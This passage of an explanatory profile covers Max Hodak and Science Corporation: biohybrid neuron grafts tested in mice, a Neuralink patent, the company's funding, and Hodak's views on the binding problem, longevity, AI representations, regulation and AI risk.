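The company tested this in mice. Its researchers loaded about 90,000 mouse neurons into a grid of wells, each 10 micrometres across and meant for one cell, and laid the grid on the brain with the cells facing down. Three weeks later, about half the wells still held labelled neurons, and fibres had grown into the cortex below. They then trained nine mice to report when light switched the implanted neurons on. Five learned, as quickly as mice whose own brain cells had been made sensitive to light.

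This is good evidence that transplanted neurons can carry a signal into a brain and that the animal can use it. But the signal was very simple, since the mice only had to notice whether the light was on, and four of the nine never learned to do so. The experiment also tested only writing to the brain. A medical device would have to read from it as well, and would need human cells that survive for years without the immune system attacking them.

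Neuralink had worked on something similar while Hodak was there. On 17 November 2026 it received a US patent on neurons that are grafted onto the cortex and grow into it, with Hodak and Mardinly among the 12 inventors. In its mouse experiments, 11 animals learned as a group to control a tone with the activity of grafted neurons, which a microscope recorded. Writing information into the brain was harder, and only three of seven mice reached the required standard. The two companies' results suggest that both reading and writing can work, although neither company has shown both in one finished device.

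The patent could also become a problem for Science, because some of its claims cover grafted cells attached to electrodes and neither company has announced a licence. A court would have to decide whether Science's design falls under those claims.

The Next Web's *Science Corp is preparing to place its first brain sensor* (2026) reported in April that Science's first test in people would leave out the neurons. The company planned to put a pea-sized sensor with 520 electrodes on the surface of a human brain, where it would only record. Murat Günel, who chairs neurosurgery at Yale School of Medicine, would place it in patients who already needed their skulls opened, for instance to relieve swelling after a stroke. Science argues that this adds no significant risk, so it intends to seek permission from hospital ethics boards rather than the US regulator.

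The operation does not appear to have taken place. Günel called a start in 2027 "optimistic", and in November 2026 he and the company were still designing the first human trials. That month, Hodak said he hoped to test a device with living neurons in a person within 16 months, or by about March 2028, which would be very fast. He did not name the disease it would treat. The sensor will show whether the electronics can sit safely on the brain and record from it, but not whether human neurons will grow out of an implant and make useful connections.

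### Hodak's present role

Hodak is chief executive of Science, which is based in Alameda, California, and had about 150 employees in April 2026. In September Darius Shahida, the chief strategy officer and an early investor, also became president, according to Inside BCI's *Science Corporation names Darius Shahida President* (2026).

Science Corporation is no longer short of money. In March 2026 it raised $230 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, making it the second most valuable brain-implant company, behind Neuralink, according to Bloomberg's *Neuralink Rival Science Raises $230 Million for Eye Implant* (2026). The backers included Khosla Ventures, Y Combinator and IQT, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies. In November it raised another $400 million, reportedly at a valuation of $3.5 billion, bringing its total to more than $900 million. According to Stan (2026) in *Science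 Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant*, the new money is for PRIMA's expansion in Europe, a US launch, research, manufacturing and the biohybrid interface.

Science also has a project outside neural engineering called Vessel, which is developing perfusion circuits for transplants and intensive care. These machines keep organs alive by pumping oxygenated fluid through them. The project is closer to the company's stated mission of restoring and extending life than to its other technology.

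The November valuation is hard to justify by the current version of PRIMA alone. Science is asking US regulators to treat its patients as a small group, and sales in Europe have barely begun. Investors must also be counting on other work, perhaps the sharper implant with a wider field of view that Science is designing, or the neurons it has so far tested only in mice.

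## Public writing and interviews on consciousness, brain interfaces and AI

Hodak publishes essays on his own site, maxhodak.com, but has explained many of his ideas in talks and podcasts. He wrote his first piece for the internet in about 2008, as a student. Neuroscientists then thought the hard problem was understanding the brain's code, and left getting electrodes into the brain to technicians. Hodak thought getting the electrodes in was the hard problem, he recalled on the neuroscientist David Eagleman's podcast (*What's the future of connecting our tech to our brains?*, Eagleman, 2025). He had given relatively few interviews when he appeared on the technology podcast Core Memory in March 2025 (*Max Hodak loves brains*), but has given many more since.

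Hodak's main essay, "The binding problem" (5 December 2025), grew out of a talk in Tokyo called "Towards Consciousness Engineering". Both are about phenomenal consciousness, or what it is like to see, hear or feel something.

### The binding problem

When a bluebird flies past, different parts of the brain process its colour, its movement and its song, yet a person experiences one bird. The binding problem is the question of how activity spread over many neurons and many milliseconds becomes a single experience.

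Hodak also asks why an experience stops where it does. Two people in conversation affect each other's brains, since speech turns a pattern of activity in one brain into vibrations that set off a related pattern in the other. They don't become one mind, whereas the two hemispheres of a single brain apparently do. In the interview *Max Hodak (co-founder Neuralink)* (2025), he said that someone who understood the difference could "redraw the border around the brain" to include a machine or another person.

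His proposed answer comes from control engineering. A feedback controller measures something, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. In the simplest case:

correction = K × (target − measurement)

where K sets how hard the controller pushes back. Hodak suggests that the edge of an experience lies where a controller spends energy to hold a representation steady. A representation is a pattern of neural activity that stands for something, such as a face. Neurons are noisy, so a pattern left alone would drift or fade. On this view, the activity that the controller holds together belongs to one experience, and activity beyond its reach does not. A photograph also stays the same, but nothing has to correct it, so it would not qualify.

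Hodak gives two brain rhythms a role in this: gamma, at roughly 30 to 100 cycles a second, and alpha, at roughly 8 to 12. Neuroscientists often associate gamma with detailed processing of what a person is looking at, and alpha with blocking signals or letting them through. The speeds are plausible for binding, since a 40-hertz cycle lasts 25 milliseconds and about four such cycles fit into one alpha cycle.

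Synchronised firing at about 40 hertz was once a very popular explanation of consciousness, but it proved disappointing. Conscious Entities' *phlegm theory* (2016), a blog post on the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's criticisms of such theories, agrees with him that nobody explained why 40 hertz should matter more than 30 or 50, or why synchronised firing at any speed should produce experience. The post is nine years older than Hodak's essay and does not address him. Hodak's version at least gives the rhythms a function, which is to keep a representation stable. They might well do that, but he would still have to explain why a stable representation feels like anything.

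Hodak puts his own confidence in the proposal at "medium-low".

### Would a thermostat qualify?

A thermostat also measures, compares and uses energy to hold something steady. Hodak could reply that a thermostat controls room temperature, which doesn't represent anything.

A computer's main memory is harder to exclude. It stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so circuits typically read every bit and restore its charge about 16 times a second. These circuits use energy to hold a representation steady, yet hardly anyone thinks a memory chip has experiences. Hodak can either accept that very simple machines are conscious or add a condition that rules them out.

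Other theories that involve control do have such a condition, which Hodak's proposal so far lacks. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, ties consciousness to the control of a living body. He regards emotions as predictions that help to regulate the body's essential variables, according to SelfAwarePatterns' *Anil Seth’s theory of consciousness* (2021). This would exclude a memory chip, which has no body to keep alive. For Mark Solms, a neuropsychologist, consciousness lies in adjusting the precision of the brain's predictions to fit the incoming signals, according to SelfAwarePatterns' *Mark Solms’ theory of consciousness* (2021). This would exclude an ordinary thermostat, which makes no predictions. Neither account is a reply to Hodak, and each has its own difficulties.

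### Can a cable join two minds?

Hodak's best evidence is the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. Surgeons used to cut it in some people with severe epilepsy to stop seizures from spreading, and in certain experiments these patients behaved as if there were two agents in one head. Hodak concludes that binding happens across the cable, "and that cable is just electrical pulses", as he told Arena Magazine. An artificial cable should then do the same job, and he has also talked about connecting an extra hemisphere over a network.

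The surgery shows at most that the corpus callosum is necessary for a unified experience. It doesn't show that this connection is enough, because the hemispheres also share deeper structures that the surgeon leaves intact. Researchers still dispute whether the patients have two streams of consciousness, since the patients act like one person in most of daily life.

Hodak's other example is Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 who are joined at the head. A bridge of tissue connects their thalami, which relay most sensory signals to the cortex. Hodak says the twins can see to some degree through each other's eyes and coordinate on a task without speaking. He told Arena Magazine that their case "really reduces [consciousness] to a classical electronic device".

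He was more careful with Y Combinator, saying it was an open question whether the bridge binds the twins' experiences or only passes information between them. In the second case, a signal from Krista's eye could reach both brains and each could form its own experience of it, much as two people can watch the same film. Hodak also says that each twin seems to have her own inner monologue and doesn't mistake her sister's for hers, which suggests two minds with an unusual channel between them. He wants researchers to find out whether a twin sees her sister's view as an extra visual field or as something more like imagination. That would help, although it would still depend on the twins' descriptions.

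The corpus callosum and the twins' bridge are living tissue, whereas a radio link could reproduce only the pattern of pulses. That would be enough if binding depends on which signals arrive and when. But Hodak thinks binding involves undiscovered physics, and a radio link might not carry its effects. The more binding depends on that physics, the less an engineer can learn from these two examples.

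### New physics

In May 2025 Hodak told Moonshots (2025), Peter Diamandis's technology podcast, that "we're still missing some physics" and that he was increasingly confident of getting it within five years. He had told Eagleman that matching the brain in silicon would take a breakthrough worth several Nobel prizes. He also says that brains consist of ordinary matter that obeys the rules of chemistry, so he doesn't mean anything supernatural.

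People usually look beyond neurons to explain consciousness because a complete account of which cells fire, and what the person then does, would leave it unclear why any of it feels like something. A new particle or field would face the same difficulty, because its equations would also describe only what matter does. To get further, Hodak would need a law that directly connects physical states to experiences. *Uploading Consciousness in 20 Years*, an OIST talk abstract, proposes "novel laws of nature" for consciousness, though it doesn't refer to him. Such a law could equally apply to networks of neurons, without changing the physics inside each neuron.

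A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Fixed buckets can't phenomenally bind* makes a related objection to a different theory, which links binding to quantum physics and topology. The commenter complains that the theory jumps from physics to minds across many levels of explanation. This objection applies less to Hodak's controller, because circuits of neurons can perform control. For the same reason, it is odd to pair the controller with new physics. Hodak may have seen the problem himself, since he told Y Combinator in March 2026 that the explanation could be new fundamental physics or something "emergent", meaning it arises from the known parts working together.

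### Seeing it for yourself

Hodak thinks people will have to test a theory of consciousness on themselves. An animal experiment can show that the animal uses a signal, but not what the signal feels like, as Nicolelis conceded about his monkeys in 2011. *Can technology explain subjective experience?* makes the same point about machines. Questioning a machine or inspecting its circuits shows only what it does, and nobody can infer experience from that without already knowing how the two are related.

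Hodak proposes an experiment to give someone a new sense. People have no organ that detects a three-dimensional field at a distance, but a brain interface could supply readings from remote sensors. If the person experienced the field directly, rather than as numbers to interpret, the engineers would learn something about how the brain produces experience. Hodak thinks this would require access to hundreds of thousands or millions of individual neurons, which is one reason he wants the biohybrid interface. An ordinary electrode excites many neighbouring cells at once, which blurs their signals together.

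A new sense wouldn't show that the controller theory is right, because rival theories could also explain it as the brain learning to use a new input. A better experiment would connect two brains, keep the signals between them constant and switch only the controller on and off. Hodak's theory predicts that the two experiences would join when the controller was on and split when it was off.

Even then, everyone else would have to rely on the participants' later reports. Researchers already rely on such reports when they study anaesthesia or stimulate the brains of awake patients. A brain interface would allow much more precise experiments, but it's an exaggeration to say that nothing else could test the theory.

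### Why patients would come first

Hodak's forecasts for brain interfaces start from the rate at which a person can output information. One bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Correctly picking one of 32 equally likely keys conveys 5 bits, so two such picks a second convey 10 bits per second.

| Method | Hodak's figure, in bits per second |
|---|---|
| Speech | about 40 |
| Typing | about 20 |
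| Decoding speech from the brain | 20 to 25 |
| Motor implants in the cortex | 5 to 10 |
| Electrodes inside a blood vessel | 0.5 |

The speech-decoding figure comes from a group at the University of California, Davis. The other figures are rough and depend on how one counts. A typist at 60 words a minute produces about five characters a second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, that would be about 24 bits per second, close to Hodak's figure. But English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which lowers the rate to about 5 bits per second.

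The comparison still supports his view that today's motor implants aren't worth brain surgery for a healthy person, though a paralysed person might gain a great deal. Hodak therefore expects the most disabled patients to get implants first. As people age, more of them become patients, and as the devices improve, smaller disabilities will justify an operation. He thinks that someone who had a stroke or an injury will eventually have an ability that healthy people envy. In December 2025 he thought this very possible within four or five years.

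He doesn't expect that ability to be faster communication. People can take in pictures and sounds at a much higher rate than they can speak, but they have no way to send out what they imagine, and an implant might provide one. An implant might also add new areas of cortex, with skills or memories of their own. He estimates that joining two brains as closely as the two hemispheres of one brain would take tens of megabits per second, at least a million times the rate of a motor implant.

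Hodak's predicted dates are ambitious, and he has revised some of them. In February 2025 he expected the first person to receive a biohybrid graft in about 2030. By May he thought a possible collaboration would make it happen much sooner, almost certainly in someone who had had a stroke. He also expected the first grafts in monkeys within a few months, but Science Corporation has so far reported results only from mice. In TechCrunch's *After Neuralink, Max Hodak is building something even wilder* (2025), he predicted that biohybrid interfaces would be available to patients in need by 2035 and "really ubiquitous" by the late 2040s.

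Hodak's predictions have been more accurate for products that were nearly finished. In December 2025 he expected to launch PRIMA in Europe the next summer, and he did. He thinks that within ten years retinal implants could provide colour vision approaching normal sharpness, and motor implants could reach a kilobit per second. He also thinks ultrasound might one day help people sleep or concentrate without an implant, though Science doesn't work on it.

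### Devices instead of drugs

Hodak argues that people are better at engineering the brain than at discovering drugs. A drug developer has to find out which molecule went wrong and how to correct it, often over a decade, and may learn at the end that the drug doesn't work. An engineer can replace the missing signal without knowing why the cells died. His examples include cochlear implants, PRIMA and deep brain stimulation, which can quickly steady the hands of a person with Parkinson's disease.

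These are real successes, but he has picked favourable cases. Drugs turned HIV from a usually fatal infection into a manageable one, and no implant could have done that. Brain devices also fail. Hodak cites a woman whose severe depression lifted as soon as her doctors switched on an experimental implant, but two earlier controlled trials of deep brain stimulation for depression found no clear advantage over sham treatment. He also dismisses Luxturna, an $850,000 gene therapy for a rare inherited form of blindness, as having little effect, but in its main trial it helped patients find their way in dim light.

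Devices also tend to replace a function without stopping the disease. Günel, the Yale neurosurgeon, told TechCrunch that an electrode can stop the tremors of Parkinson's but not its progression. He hopes transplanted cells could stop the progression too, which would make the biohybrid interface as much a biological treatment as an electronic one.

### Living to a thousand

Hodak calls brain interfaces a "longevity-adjacent story". He reasons that if the brain is the only organ that matters, medicine could keep it alive and connect it to artificial senses and limbs instead of having to cure heart disease or cancer. He says he would be disappointed to be "murdered by my pancreas". He told Y Combinator it was "very possible" that the first people to live to 1,000 are already alive, and that there might be many. He told TechCrunch that by 2035 a first patient might have to choose between dying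 of pancreatic cancer and being "inserted into the matrix".

Brains age too, so Hodak suggests linking a dying person's brain to another, perhaps a spouse's, for the last year of life. The two brains would gradually come to share memories and habits, so that the death of one would be like a stroke from which the joint person recovered.

He prefers this to copying a brain into a computer if the scan destroys the original. The copy would believe it was the same person, but he says that wouldn't make him feel better about dying of cancer. He cares about continuity of experience and would accept a changed personality to keep it. Some of his friends would instead be satisfied if something with their character and aims carried on. Hodak doubts that arguing can settle the disagreement.

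His plan works only if the linked brains share a single experience. If they were only well connected, the survivor would have many of the dead person's memories, but the dead person would be gone. So the most hopeful part of his view of longevity depends on a theory of binding in which he has medium-low confidence.

### Artificial intelligence

Hodak thinks language models and the brain are arriving at similar representations, and he dismisses the idea that the models are "stochastic parrots" that merely repeat patterns of words. In part of the brain's temporal cortex, neurons form a kind of map of objects, with one location for a vase and another for a zebra. Image models develop comparable maps.

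He cites the platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola set out in 2024. They measured how much models agree about which items are similar, such as whether a photograph of a dog is closer to a wolf than to a car. More capable vision models agreed more with one another, and better language models agreed more with vision models. The researchers suggested that all the models were approaching the same statistical model of the world. But the highest agreement between language and vision models was only about 0.16, where 1 is perfect, and the researchers acknowledged that it was unclear how to interpret that score.

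Later evidence is mixed. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) showed that a program could translate one text model's representations into another's without any matched examples, which would be hard if the two had little in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that larger networks can look more alike just because of their size. Correcting for this removed much of the apparent overall convergence, although there was still overlap between models in which items were close neighbours. Hodak's claim that models have found "the same things" as the brain is therefore too strong.

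Similar representations wouldn't make the models conscious, and Hodak doesn't say they would. He thinks intelligence and consciousness are separate, and he told Arena Magazine it was "not clear to what degree LLMs are conscious". Experts disagree about whether AI is conscious. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, thinks it has become conscious, according to *Nobel-Winning Computer Scientist Says AI Has Become Conscious* (Landymore, 2026). In the interview *The AI Consciousness Trap with Dr. Anil Seth* (Troy, 2026), Seth argued that today's AI isn't conscious.

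Hodak thinks the uncertainty makes it risky to replace human minds with machines. Arena Magazine paraphrases him as saying that uploaded minds might grow more intelligent while their experience ended, and nobody could reliably tell. The worry follows from his view that behaviour can't reveal experience, since an upload that felt nothing could still say it was fine.

In May 2025 Hodak said that artificial general intelligence and superintelligence were "definitely happening", and he often says that he can't see past 2035. He also suggested that agency might remain with humans, because the models of the time acted only when someone prompted them. This argument has dated quickly, as AI agents now carry out long tasks with little prompting. He thought people who merged with AI would have a huge advantage, and that societies needed to think about this.

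### Regulation and risk

Hodak's criticism of regulation is about medicine. He told Scientific American in June 2026 that American rules, though well meant, can delay a treatment's first use in a patient by years after there is clear evidence that it is worth trying, even when the patient is terminally ill. He said new factories also take years in the United States, while competitors abroad increasingly build them in months. He warned that within a decade the most advanced treatments might all be available only in other countries. PRIMA's earlier approval in Europe fits his complaint. But Hodak stands to gain from faster approvals, and he didn't say which safeguards he would give up. He has also called the US regulator "a necessarily conservative body" whose staff care and work hard.

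In the same interview he said that private money was replacing public funding in much of American science, just as experiments were becoming more expensive. He partly blamed scientists for losing public support. He argued that people who struggle to pay for food and rent won't want to fund distant research unless someone explains how technology makes things affordable.

Hodak says it would be "a catastrophe" if new treatments led people to spend ten times as much on healthcare. By contrast, people happily spend far more in total on phones and computers, even though these have become much cheaper. He put the initial cost of PRIMA at about $200,000 a procedure. He expects successful brain interfaces eventually to break the present system of paying for care, but he hasn't offered a replacement.

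Hodak is fairly relaxed about the security of brain implants. When TechCrunch asked about hacking, he said he worried "a lot more about Twitter", because people can already manipulate others through their eyes. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), an essay published by MIT, argues instead that neural interfaces carry the highest stakes of any use of AI in the coming decade and that careless development could cause people to lose control of their own minds. Hodak's answer is reasonable for PRIMA, which can only send a small picture to the retina, but much less reassuring for a device that could write to hundreds of thousands of neurons in the cortex.

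Hodak told Y Combinator that his "p(doom)", his estimate of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe, is above zero but "well below" 50%. He also said greater intelligence has been dangerous in the past, since humans came to dominate the planet and now keep their closest living relatives in enclosures. He has said little about how to align AI systems with human interests, or whether and how governments should regulate them.
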